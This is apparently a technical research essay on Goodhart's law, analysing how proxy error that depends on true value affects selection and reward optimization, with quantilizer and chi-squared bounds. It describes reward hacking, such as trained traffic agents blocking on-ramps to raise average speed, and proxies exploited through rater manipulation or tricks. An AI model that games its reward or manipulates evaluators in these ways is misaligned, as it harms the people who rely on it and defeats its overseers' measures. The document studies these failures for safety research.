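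Kwa and colleagues warn that such transformations can create errors of their own. A stock-trading agent whose rewards are clipped to a fixed range has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond that range. Clipping can also be harmless, as in their example of Atari games, where researchers commonly limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. A logarithm preserves the order of all scores, so it keeps more information than clipping, but an agent that maximizes the average logarithm of its profit will still avoid some risks that would raise its average profit.

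### When errors grow with the true value

Thomas and Kwa argue that the effects of ambitious plans vary more and are harder to evaluate, which suggests that errors grow with value. Whether they do depends on where the errors come from. In the discussion under *how much do you believe your results*, a post about noisy estimates of how much good an intervention does, one commenter guesses that the standard error of a measurement is proportional to the size of the effect. Another objects that in a randomized trial the standard error depends on the number of participants and how much they vary, and that a larger trial reduces it whatever the effect's size. The objection is right about sampling error, but a larger trial doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how many people a programme will reach. That kind of mistake multiplies the effect, so the resulting error is larger when the effect is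 larger.

Reward models may have a similar problem with exceptional answers. Zhang and colleagues say that reward models can't reliably distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones, and that the base policy produces too few excellent responses to learn from. They tested a remedy in which a language model writes a grading rubric after comparing pairs of answers from stronger models. On general prompts, a policy trained with a rubric refined on one pair of good answers won 33.5% of comparisons against a reference model. The win rate was 36.8% with one pair of great answers and 39.7% with four varied pairs. The model that wrote the rubrics also judged the comparisons. The results suggest that distinguishing among the best answers helps, but they don't show whether reward models make larger errors on those answers.

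Peer review gives a more direct, if imperfect, comparison. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) compared reviewers' scores with later citations for papers submitted in 2014 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that they had chaired. They used the logarithm of citations because the raw counts were heavy-tailed. The correlation was 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace and 0.05 among the 414 accepted ones. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

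Part of that difference would appear even if reviewers judged all papers equally well. Accepted papers were about the top quarter, and their scores are closer together than those of rejected papers, which lowers the correlation. If scores were normally distributed, decisions followed them exactly, and errors were the same size for all papers, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply one of about 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed 0.05 is slightly less than two standard errors below 0.15, so it is weak evidence that good papers are harder to judge. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge.

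The conference repeated its consistency check in 2021, when two independent committees reviewed the same sample of papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that decisions would become more arbitrary if the conference accepted fewer papers. That finding doesn't show that errors grow with quality either, because reviewers whose errors were equally large for every paper would also disagree more about a smaller top group.

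If exceptional work is harder to judge and the errors go in both directions, strong selection works better, because the best outcomes get a disproportionate share of very high scores (see the last column of the first table). This benefit disappears if exceptional work is systematically underrated, as when a reward model marks down good answers of an unfamiliar kind. It can also disappear if very bad outcomes are just as hard to judge. This may happen when a base policy produces the strangest bad answers as rarely as excellent ones, because a reward model trained on its outputs has then seen few examples of either.

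## The worst that dependent error can do, and limits on the harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that an error that depends on true value can make strong selection arbitrarily harmful, even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value. Some guarantees hold under any dependence, but they work by limiting how far optimization moves from the base policy.

### Unbiased errors with equal variance

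In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction, the true value V is never positive, and worse outcomes are exponentially rarer. V has density e^v for v ≤ 0, so its average is −1 and its standard deviation is 1. At each true value v, the error is a fixed negative number half the time. The other half of the time it follows a power law, so that

P(X > x | V = v) = ½ · (η/x)^(3 + 1/(1 − v)) for x ≥ η.

They choose the scale η and the negative number separately at each v, so that the error always averages zero and always has variance ε². (The negative number has to be minus the power law's mean. The paper's appendix prints twice that, a slip that doesn't affect the tail.)

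The error distribution differs between true values only in its tail. The tail exponent is 4 at v = 0 and 3.25 at v = −3, and it approaches 3 as outcomes get worse. With ε = 1, an error above 10 is five times as likely at v = −3 as at v = 0, and an error above 1,000 is about 160 times as likely.

By the conditional-tail formula, the density of V among outcomes that pass the threshold t is proportional to e^v · (η/(t − v))^(3 + 1/(1 − v)). At high thresholds, nearly all of its variation with v comes from the factor

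exp( v − ln t / (1 − v) ).

The v in the exponent favours better outcomes, because the base policy produces them more often. The other term favours worse outcomes, because their errors have thicker tails. The two balance where (1 − v)² = ln t, so the most common true value among the selected outcomes is about

1 − √(ln t).

This has no lower limit, but it falls extremely slowly. The averages below come from integrating the density numerically with ε = 1.

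| Threshold t | Share passing | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1 in 29 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 1 in 4,300 | −0.86 |
| 10 | 1 in 40,000 | −1.13 |
| 100 | 1 in 80 million | −1.88 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 180 billion | −2.37 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 10¹⁸ | −3.14 |

Selection raises the average true value at first, and the average falls below the base policy's only when fewer than about one in 13,000 outcomes pass. Even when only one in 80 million passes, the average is less than one standard deviation below the base policy's. The most common value among the selected outcomes would be −10 only if the threshold were above 10⁵². The theorem shows that a fixed mean and variance can't rule out unlimited harm, but a developer who selected on this particular proxy would hardly notice any harm.

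The fall is so slow because the tails are smooth. Suppose V is the same, but the error is +1 or −1 with equal probability for every outcome better than −5. For an outcome with v at or below −5, suppose the error is 1 − v with probability 1/(1 + (1 − v)²), and −1/(1 − v) otherwise. The error still averages zero and has variance 1 at every true value, and its tail is now light. No score can exceed 1, and only outcomes at or below −5 can score exactly 1. About one outcome in 7,100 does, and the average true value of those outcomes is −5.8. The harm can therefore also arrive early, and a developer gets little protection from making the error's mean and variance the same at every true value.

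### Heavy tails that come from the dependence

In the second case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, V is exponentially distributed with mean 1, so the worst possible outcome is 0. Large errors are likelier where V is small:

P(X > x | V = v) = exp( −v · ( (x/η)^(b−1) − 1 ) ) for x > η.

Here η is the smallest possible error and b controls the shape of the tail. Averaging this over V gives the overall tail,

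P(X > x) = (η/x)^(b−1),

which is a power law and therefore heavy. Yet if b is 2 or more, the error is light-tailed at every true value above zero. At b = 3, for instance, it falls as fast as a normal tail at each fixed v. The heavy tail appears only when outcomes with different true values are mixed, because outcomes with V close to zero have errors on a much larger scale.

So a developer can't check the tail of the error separately from its dependence on true value. Suppose b = 3, in which case strong selection sends the average V to 0, but an analyst assumes independence. If she measures errors over all outcomes, she will find a heavy tail and conclude from Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues that the average V will return to 1. If she measures errors only among outcomes with similar true values, she will find a light tail and conclude from Theorem 6 that the gain will be unlimited.

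(Mixing can't make a tail lighter. If the average of e^(aX) is finite overall, it is finite at almost every true value, so an error that is light-tailed overall is light-tailed at almost every v.)

The speed of the fall follows from the conditional-tail formula. The density of V among outcomes that pass is proportional to

exp( −v · ((t − v)/η)^(b−1) ),

which for v much smaller than t is nearly exp( −v · (t/η)^(b−1) ). That is the shape of an exponential distribution with mean (η/t)^(b−1), so the average V of the selected outcomes tends to zero at that rate.

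Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasize that V falls faster when the error's overall tail is lighter (larger b). With η = 1 and a threshold of 20, the average V is about 0.05 at b = 2 and 0.0025 at b = 3. But one outcome in 20 passes that threshold at b = 2, and only one in 400 at b = 3. The share of outcomes that pass is the area under the density above, which is also (η/t)^(b−1). At high thresholds the average V is therefore roughly equal to the share passing, whatever b is. Keeping the best one in 400 gives an average V of about 0.0025 at either value of b.

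These formulas hold only once the threshold is high enough. At b = 3 and η = 1, 13% of outcomes pass a threshold of 4, and their average V rises to 1.8 because outcomes with V above 3 always pass. The average drops below 1 when fewer than about 3% of outcomes pass, reaching 0.14 when one in 98 passes and 0.0025 when one in 400 passes. In this example, unlike El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, the harm occurs within the range of ordinary best-of-N selection.

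### Capping how much likelier any outcome can become

In all these examples, the harm depends on how hard the developer selects, so stopping early limits it. A paper by MIRI research fellow Jessica Taylor, announced in 2015, turns this idea into a guarantee. Taylor was concerned about agents that maximize expected utility when their utility function leaves something out. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. She proposed replacing the maximizer with a quantilizer.

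A q-quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's outputs, ranked by proxy score. This is the same as threshold selection with the share of passing outcomes fixed at q. Since the quantilizer only discards outputs and rescales the rest, no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

E_new[c] ≤ E[c] / q.

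The cost can be anything, including harms nobody thought to measure, and can depend on the proxy's error in any way. Among all policies that satisfy this inequality for every possible cost, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score.

The true value V has a sharper bound. At worst, selection picks the fraction q of outcomes with the lowest V, so the new average V is at least the average of that fraction under the base policy. If V is normal, this lower bound is 2.67 standard deviations below the mean for q = 1% and 3.37 below for q = 0.1%. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, the lower bound for q = 1 in 80 million is −19.2, while the actual average is −1.88.

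Best-of-N selection has a similar guarantee. It can return a given output only if that output is among the N samples, so the output's probability is at most N times its probability under the base policy. If the base policy gives a dangerous answer once in a billion samples, best-of-1,000 returns that answer at most once in a million times, however highly the proxy rates it. The KL-penalized optimum has no such cap when scores have no upper limit, because its factor e^(U/β) can be arbitrarily large.

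The cap applies to each complete item the quantilizer draws. Suppose an agent takes ten actions in sequence, choosing each at random from the top 10% of those available. No single action becomes more than ten times as likely, but the whole sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. To cap the probability of a harmful plan at ten times its original level, the agent would have to rank complete plans and draw one from the top 10%.

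### A guarantee from correlation

A quantilizer limits the harm but doesn't ensure a gain. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derived a bound that sometimes guarantees one. They define a proxy as a score with a positive correlation r to true reward under the base policy, and say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has lower true reward than the base policy.

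The bound measures distance from the base policy with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E_new[ π(y)/π₀(y) ] − 1,

where π is the new policy and π₀ the base policy. Writing σ for standard deviations under the base policy, the bound is

( E_new[V] − E[V] ) / σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ ( E_new[U] − E[U] ) / σ_U − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ].

It holds for any policy that never produces outputs the base policy couldn't.

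A short derivation shows why dependence doesn't matter. Rescale V and U to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and write

U = rV + √(1 − r²) · Z.

This defines Z, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with V, though it may depend on V in other ways. If w is the factor by which the new policy multiplies each output's probability, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

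E_new[Z] = E[ (w − 1) · Z ] ≤ √( E[(w − 1)²] ) = √χ².

So Z can account for at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) of the rise in the proxy, and the rest must come from V. The argument also works with heavy tails, provided U and V have finite variances.

When selection keeps a share q of outputs, χ² equals 1/q − 1. The table applies the bound to a proxy with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9 with true value. All gains are in standard deviations.

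| Share kept | χ² | Gain in proxy | Gain in V guaranteed by the bound | Floor from the quantilizer, if V is normal | Gain in V if V and U are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.72 |
| 25% | 3 | 1.27 | 0.57 | −1.27 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.75 | 0.50 | −1.75 | 1.58 |
| 1% | 99 | 2.67 | −1.86 | −2.67 | 2.40 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 3.37 | −11.6 | −3.37 | 3.03 |

Keeping the best 10% is certain to improve on the base policy, whatever the dependence between error and true value. Keeping the best 1% would be certain to improve on it only if the correlation were above 0.96. At 0.1%, the bound is weaker than the quantilizer's floor. As selection gets stronger, the guaranteed gain always disappears eventually, because the proxy's gain grows more slowly than √χ².

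The bound is often very conservative. In the earlier example, where one output in 10,000 was a hack with a high score, the correlation between proxy and true value was about 0.70. The bound guarantees a gain only when the developer keeps more than about 22% of outputs, but she could keep only one output in 3,500 and still have an average true value well above the base policy's.

She also has to know the correlation, and rare extreme scores can make it hard to estimate. Suppose instead that the hacks score 1,000 and have a true value of 0. They raise the variance of the score from 2 to about 102, so the correlation falls to about 0.1. But 90% of random samples of 1,000 labelled outputs would contain no hacks, and from such a sample she would estimate the correlation at about 0.7.

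For very mild optimization, one can say exactly what happens. With V and U rescaled as before, multiply each output's probability by 1 + cU. The new average of V is then

E[ V · (1 + cU) ] = c · r,

and the new average of U is c. True value rises by exactly r times as much as the proxy, however the error depends on V. The restriction is that 1 + cU can't be negative. If the lowest score is two standard deviations below the mean, c can be at most ½, and a correlation of 0.9 gives a gain of 0.45.

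Weakly optimizing any proxy that is positively correlated with true utility therefore raises expected true utility. The KL-penalized optimum behaves the same way for light-tailed proxy scores U when β is large, because e^(U/β) is then close to 1 + U/β for nearly all outputs.

### Why a KL limit gives no such bound

The derivation above works only if the divergence bounds the average of Z, the part of the score that is uncorrelated with true value. The chi-squared divergence does this for every Z with a finite variance. KL divergence does it only if the upper tail of Z is light, because the corresponding inequality involves the average of e^(λZ), which is infinite for every λ > 0 when the tail is heavy.

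In the earlier example with the tail x⁻³, putting a probability of one in 100,000 beyond one million raised the mean by about 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The original probability beyond one million was 10⁻¹⁸, so the chi-squared divergence of the same change is about (10⁻⁵)² / 10⁻¹⁸, or 100 million. It is so much larger because chi-squared divergence depends on how many times likelier an output has become, whereas KL divergence depends only on the logarithm of that ratio.

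With heavy-tailed error, a huge rise in the proxy at a small KL divergence is no evidence that true utility V has risen. If V is light-tailed, a tight KL limit still rules out a large fall in V, by Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues.

If the error's tail falls like x⁻² or more slowly, the error has infinite variance. If V has finite variance, the score's variance is then infinite too, so the correlation is undefined and the chi-squared bound doesn't apply, though the quantilizer's cap still does.

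### Experiments, and the cost of staying close

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on both divergences in five tasks. In one, a few autonomous cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is shorter total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved fast while other drivers waited indefinitely. The other four tasks were setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients, training a language model from human feedback, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world.

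Most of these tasks have many steps, so Laidlaw and colleagues applied the divergence to the distribution of situations a policy encounters and actions it takes over time. Comparing only the choices made in each situation isn't enough. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step ended up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost no penalty on individual choices can guarantee true reward in general. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two approaches are equivalent.

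The table shows median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
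| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, optimizing the proxy without a penalty was much worse than not optimizing, and both penalties prevented this. The difference between the penalties is less clear. For the language model, where a larger reward model supplied the true, or gold, reward, the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between runs under the KL penalty. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on situations alone scored −10.24, better than either penalty in the table. Each figure comes from the best of several penalty strengths, which a developer who couldn't observe the true reward would have trouble finding.

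The bound suggests a penalty of strength σ_U · √(1 − r²) on the square root of χ², but it doesn't guarantee that training will find an improvement. In tasks with many steps, there may be no available policy that produces the required mix of situations, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that an improvement is hard to guarantee in general. They also note that Huang and co-authors proposed the chi-squared divergence for training from human feedback in mainly theoretical work in 2024.

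The pandemic task also shows that such a penalty can prevent most of the possible improvement. Training on the true reward improved on the base policy by 9.6 points, while training with the chi-squared penalty in the table improved on it by 1.1. The proxy ignored the political cost of some decisions, and a penalty strong enough to contain the resulting errors seems to have kept the policy close to the base policy. In the traffic and insulin tasks, by contrast, the same kind of penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement.

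A cap on probabilities restricts excellent outputs as much as harmful ones. If the base policy finds a brilliant proof once in ten billion attempts, choosing the best of 1,000 attempts finds it at most once in ten million times, even with a perfect proxy. A developer can loosen the cap by increasing the number of attempts, but this loosens the bound on every harm by the same factor. She can avoid that trade-off only by starting from a base policy that produces good outputs more often or harmful ones less often.

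## Whether independence is a cautious or a hopeful assumption

Best-of-1,000 selection can make a dangerous answer up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy. But if the proxy's error X is independent of the true value V, and a dangerous answer is one whose true value is below some fixed level, the same selection can't make a dangerous answer more likely. Assuming independence therefore rules out most of what people fear from a bad proxy, and in that sense the assumption is hopeful.

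One can also argue that independence is a cautious assumption, meaning that it makes optimization look worse than it is. If errors are independent of true value, they can be partly predicted from the score, because a high score usually contains a positive error. Developers train reward models to predict quality, and that training should remove any error that can be predicted from the score.

### The hopeful reading

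Written out with its premises, the hopeful reading is:

1. The error has the same distribution at every true value.
2. Optimization multiplies each output's probability by a factor w(U) that never falls as the proxy score U rises.
3. So optimization favours a better outcome at least as much as a worse one, and expected true value can't end below the base policy's average.

To prove the third line, let m(v) = E[w(v + X)] be the average factor for outcomes with true value v. Because of independence, the same X serves for every v. Raising v raises v + X whatever the error is, so m(v) never falls as v rises. The change in expected true value is

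E_new[V] − E[V] = Cov(V, m(V)) / E[m(V)].

Now let V′ be a second, independent draw of the true value. Then

Cov(V, m(V)) = ½ · E[ (V − V′) · (m(V) − m(V′)) ] ≥ 0,

because the two brackets never have opposite signs. This covers best-of-N selection and the KL-penalized optimum (where it exists) as well as the threshold case that *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves. The same steps work if a variable that is 1 when V exceeds some level c, and 0 otherwise, replaces the first V in the covariance. The probability of exceeding c therefore can't fall either, whatever c is, which gives the claim about dangerous answers.

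The proof requires only that a better outcome be at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score. Some dependent errors meet that condition, including those of the halved score in the earlier normal example. The example of good and poor answers violates it, since poor answers reach a score of 6 far more often than good ones.

Unbiasedness cannot replace independence, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction showed. Thomas and Kwa give a simpler construction that works for any true utility V with a finite mean and no lower bound. At each very bad value of V, the error is plus or minus some amount with equal odds, and that amount grows so fast as outcomes get worse that terrible outcomes outweigh good ones at high scores.

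Even when the error is independent of true utility V, optimizing harder can lower the average V. Suppose V is standard normal and the error is 0 for 90% of outputs and 10 for the rest, whatever their quality. Outputs that score at least 2 have an average V of 0.40. Raising the threshold to 7 lowers the average to 0.004, because nearly everything that passes has the error of 10. At a threshold of 12, the average rises to 2.37. No threshold brings the average below zero, the base policy's level, but this guarantee only covers selection rules that favour higher scores. A developer who distrusted very high scores and picked outputs scoring close to 7 would get an average V of about −3.

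### When more optimization never hurts

A stronger condition on the error, log-concavity, rules out these reversals. A density g is log-concave if its logarithm, ℓ, never bends upward. The normal density is log-concave because its logarithm is a downward parabola. The exponential and logistic densities are also log-concave, but no heavy-tailed density is.

If X is independent of V and has a log-concave density, the regression curve r(u) = E[V | U = u] never falls. At a score of u, the density of V is proportional to f(v) · g(u − v), where f is V's original density. Moving up to a score of u + d multiplies that density by a factor whose logarithm is

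ℓ(u + d − v) − ℓ(u − v).

This is the rise in ℓ over an interval of length d that starts at u − v. A larger v moves the interval to the left, and because ℓ never bends upward, its rise over the interval can't get smaller. So the factor never decreases as v increases, and by the covariance argument above, the average of V can't go down.

Raising the threshold, increasing N or reducing β shifts probability from lower scores to higher ones. If the regression curve never falls, none of these changes can reduce the expected true value, so a developer who was sure of both conditions would have no reason related to V to stop early.

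No weaker condition on the error works for every V. Suppose the true value can only be a or b, where b is better. At a score of u, the odds of b against a are proportional to g(u − b) / g(u − a). If ℓ bends upward somewhere and a and b are close enough together, those odds fall as the score rises over some range.

Having light tails is a much weaker condition than log-concavity. In the earlier example with rare gross errors, the error is light-tailed and independent, yet the regression curve drops steeply between scores of 6 and 8. Theorem 6 still applies, but it only describes the limit.

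Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed a decline in true utility, which Kwa and colleagues suggested dependence might explain. An independent, light-tailed error that isn't log-concave could also produce a decline over the range tested. But it couldn't take true utility below the base policy's level, as long as optimization works only through the score. A fall below that level is therefore better evidence of dependence than a decline from a peak.

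### The cautious reading

The opposite argument starts from how a proxy comes to exist:

1. Developers fit a proxy to data about true value, so its scores should come close to the average true value of the outputs that receive them.
2. Independent error leaves a gap between the two that one could correct from the score alone.
3. So a trained proxy should withstand selection better than the theorems predict.

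The example with gross errors shows how much that correction can help. Outputs with raw scores above 8 have an average V of only 0.14. If a developer replaces each raw score with the average true value at that score and selects the same number of outputs, those outputs have raw scores of roughly 5.7 to 6.0 and an average V of 2.75. She has learned nothing new about any particular output. She only knows that a raw score of 8 is more likely to come from a gross error than from a superb answer.

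Two kinds of dependence discussed earlier suggest that independence is a cautious assumption when errors are heavy-tailed. Independence predicts no lasting gain from strong selection, but there can be one if the score is calibrated or if the errors are largest for the best outcomes.

The main illustration in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* takes V and X to be independent, with densities that fall like exp(−√|x|), and makes the error twice as wide as the true value. In the limit, selection then achieves nothing. A reader, rotatingpaguro, commented that their instinct was to use an elliptical distribution instead, in which the joint density depends only on a weighted sum of squares, ax² + by². Extreme errors and extreme true values then tend to occur together.

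This change reverses the result. Divide V and X each by its own width, so that the joint distribution looks the same in every direction. The score U then measures how far a point lies along one particular direction. V has a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, and by symmetry the second part averages zero at every score. What remains is

E[V | U = u] = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²),

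where σ_V and σ_X are the two widths. With an error twice as wide as the true value, that is one fifth of the score, and it grows without limit. The error still averages zero at every true value and is uncorrelated with V, exactly as under independence.

Training makes scores match average true value only where there are labels, but the theorems concern scores far above those of nearly all labeled examples. This weakens the case for reading independence as a cautious assumption.

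### What the participants say

The authors and their critics have argued about whether the assumption is too cautious or too hopeful. In an exchange with Thomas Kwa that appears in *All of Alex_Altair's Comments + Replies*, Alex_Altair objected to the word "catastrophic". He argued that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and that an AI company might read the theorems as proof that the worst case is harmless.

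Kwa replied that the word was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model that loses one skill completely while it learns another. He agreed that under independence, utility can't fall below zero, the base policy's average. Earlier work had already formalized cases in which optimizing for one goal damages another, and he and Thomas thought it more interesting to show that bad outcomes are possible even when error and utility are independent. A result with unlimited harm would have needed an assumption about dependence, and they couldn't think of a simple one. He also said he considers extremal Goodhart more important overall, though they weren't trying to model it.

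In reply, Kwa treats independence as a concession to optimists, arguing that optimization can fail even with harm ruled out. That is right as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't follow that a real proxy, whose errors do depend on true value, must do at least as badly. The proxy in the elliptical example has dependent errors and does far better.

One of the post's two authors also gave a reason to expect near-independence. Some features of a plan, such as a solution to a real safety problem, raise its rating and make it better. Others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan. Features that produce enormous errors, like a trick that gets the rater to type a huge number into the rating box, probably have little effect on the plan's quality. The author was less confident that features which make a plan extremely good have little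 effect on the error.

This is a better defence of Theorem 5 than of Theorem 6. If huge errors come from tricks that don't affect quality, outcomes with huge errors have the usual distribution of V. The tail weight h(v) is then 1 everywhere, which is enough for Theorem 5's conclusion when V is light enough. Theorem 6 relies on the half that the author doubted, because its unlimited gain comes from extremely good outcomes, and the error must not count against them. The same comment describes the proxy as "some estimator's best estimate" of true value, which is hard to reconcile with independence because a best estimate in the usual statistical sense is calibrated.

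The same side, when asked whether the reasoning was circular, conceded that they had proved the independent case because it was easier than more realistic ones. They still thought the result was useful, partly because independence sometimes holds approximately. How much approximate independence helps depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose half the answers are good and half are poor, and the errors on poor answers are 10% wider. With a power-law tail of x⁻³, good answers make up 43% of those that pass a very high threshold, compared with 50% under exact independence. With normal errors, their share falls toward zero as the threshold rises, but it gets close to zero only at thresholds that no developer would reach.

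Drake Thomas was more optimistic about relaxing the assumption. In replies to rotatingpaguro, reproduced in *All of rotatingpaguro's Comments + Replies*, he called independence "absolutely a strong assumption" but expected similar results to hold without it. His example was a theorem that would rule out catastrophic Goodhart whenever the error is light-tailed at every value of true utility. The counterexample with error only in the middle of the range shows that this condition doesn't guarantee an unlimited gain, and the example of good and poor answers shows that it doesn't even rule out harm.

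Other readers thought independence left out the main danger. One commenter thought catastrophic Goodhart was much more likely to come from noise that depends on what we care about than from independent, heavy-tailed noise. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* made the same complaint and gave examples. Smiles usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with more lifeless copies of smiling faces than humans. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually informative, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer didn't expect such effects to behave at all like independent noise.

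A further objection is that the proxy U and the true value V may be two arbitrary functions that happen to agree on familiar cases. If they are completely unrelated elsewhere, the error X = U − V depends strongly on V, with a correlation of −0.71 when U and V have equal variances. But selecting for high U then leaves the distribution of V unchanged, so the selected outcomes are no worse on average than the pool they came from. Selection does harm only if worse outcomes are more likely to score highly, which requires the proxy to be wrong in a particular direction.

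### Which way the assumption errs

The table compares the limit of strong threshold selection under each kind of dependence with the prediction from independence. Under independence, the gain is unlimited for light-tailed error (Theorem 6) and zero for heavy-tailed error (Theorem 5). "Right" means the prediction still holds. For light-tailed error, no dependence can improve on an unlimited gain, so assuming independence can overstate the danger only at finite thresholds. For heavy-tailed error, the assumption can overstate or understate the danger.

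| How the error depends on V | Light-tailed error: independence … | Heavy-tailed error: independence … |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score | is right if scores have no upper limit, otherwise understates the danger | overstates the danger |
| Average error linear in V, better outcomes still score higher on average | is right | is right |
| Average error linear in V, better outcomes score lower on average | understates the danger | is right |
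| Average score highest at one middling V, noise independent | understates the danger | is right |
| Score unrelated to V | understates the danger | is right |
| Larger errors for better outcomes | is right in the limit, can overstate the danger before it | overstates the danger |
| Larger errors for worse outcomes | understates the danger, unless outcomes often reach the top scores on true value alone | understates the danger |
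| Larger errors for middling outcomes, equally on both sides of the average | understates the danger | is right |
| Extreme errors and extreme values together (elliptical) | is right | overstates the danger if the error is wider than V |

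## Dependence that optimization itself creates

So far, the dependence between error X and true value V has been a fixed feature of the base policy's outputs. Optimization can also create dependence, by selecting outcomes or by taking resources away from whatever the proxy leaves out. Training can also reach outputs that the base policy almost never produces, or change the people whose reactions the proxy measures. A theorem about one fixed joint distribution of X and V can represent some of these effects but not others.

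### Selection

Suppose X and V are independent standard normals and a developer keeps every outcome that scores at least 2. Among the 7.9% that pass, the correlation between X and V is −0.73. An outcome with a large error didn't need a high true value to pass, and an outcome with a high true value didn't need a large error. This is Berkson's paradox: two independent causes of selection become negatively correlated among the selected cases. (Joseph Berkson described it in hospital patients.)

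Theorems 5 and 6 already account for this effect, because they assume that proxy error and true utility are independent only among the base policy's outputs, not among the selected ones. Here the selected outcomes are still better than average despite the negative correlation.

When errors are heavy-tailed, selection can also reverse the correlation between the score U and V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a V spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an independent error X that follows a power law. In the table, X is never below 0.01, and P(X > x) = (0.01/x)³ for x ≥ 0.01.

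| Threshold t | Share passing | Correlation of U and V among those that pass | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.9996 | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | 1 in 200 | −0.40 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 20,000 | −0.30 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 in 2.7 million | −0.11 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850 million | −0.02 | 0.53 |

An outcome with true value v passes a threshold t of 1.01 or more only if its error is at least t − v. With this tail, errors above a given size average 1.5 times that size. Worse outcomes need larger errors to pass, so they overshoot the threshold by more on average and end up with higher scores. With exponential errors, every outcome that passes overshoots by the same amount on average, and the correlation between true value and score is exactly zero. With normal errors, the average overshoot shrinks as the required error grows, so the correlation stays positive.

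El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that at the lowest threshold where every outcome needs such an error (1.01 here), the correlation approaches a negative limit as the error becomes small relative to V. The limit depends on the tail's exponent and is most negative, at −½, for the tail x⁻³.

None of this puts the average V below the base policy's. Among outcomes that pass, the density of V is proportional to (t − v)⁻³, which rises with v. Integrating gives

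E[V | U ≥ t] = t / (2t − 1),

which is above ½ at every threshold. The negative correlation only compares the selected outcomes with one another. Compared with the outcomes that failed, they are still better on average.

A developer who checked only the outputs she had selected could therefore misjudge her proxy badly. At a threshold of 1.01, the proxy ranks those outputs in the wrong order, even though using it to select them produced an average V of 0.99.

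El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest as a rule of thumb that if U and V have an overall correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% of outcomes can be counterproductive. That figure is much too high for the tail x⁻³, where the average V keeps rising until only about 12% of outcomes remain.

### Shared resources

A proxy usually leaves out some of what people care about, and improving the score can use up resources that the omitted things need. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of attributes. True value rises with every attribute, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a combination of attributes is feasible only if a cost function, which also rises with every attribute, stays within a limit. The system can take any feasible route that eventually brings the proxy to its highest feasible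 value.

By the first theorem, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which this is harmful. For any level of true value, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then for any level of true value, however low, optimization eventually ends below it if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so no weaker condition guarantees unlimited harm for every such proxy.

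Their example is a platform that recommends content. True value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the platform starts with the values in the first row below, and none of the four can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
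|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| Spare resources used up | 2.8 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 18.6 |
| Best balance | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The error here is minus the sum of diversity and well-being. If that sum varies independently of the score while nobody is optimizing, the error is Berkson error, apart from a constant. Selection alone could never do harm with such an error. Optimization does harm here because it takes resources away from diversity and well-being, so they are no longer independent of the score.

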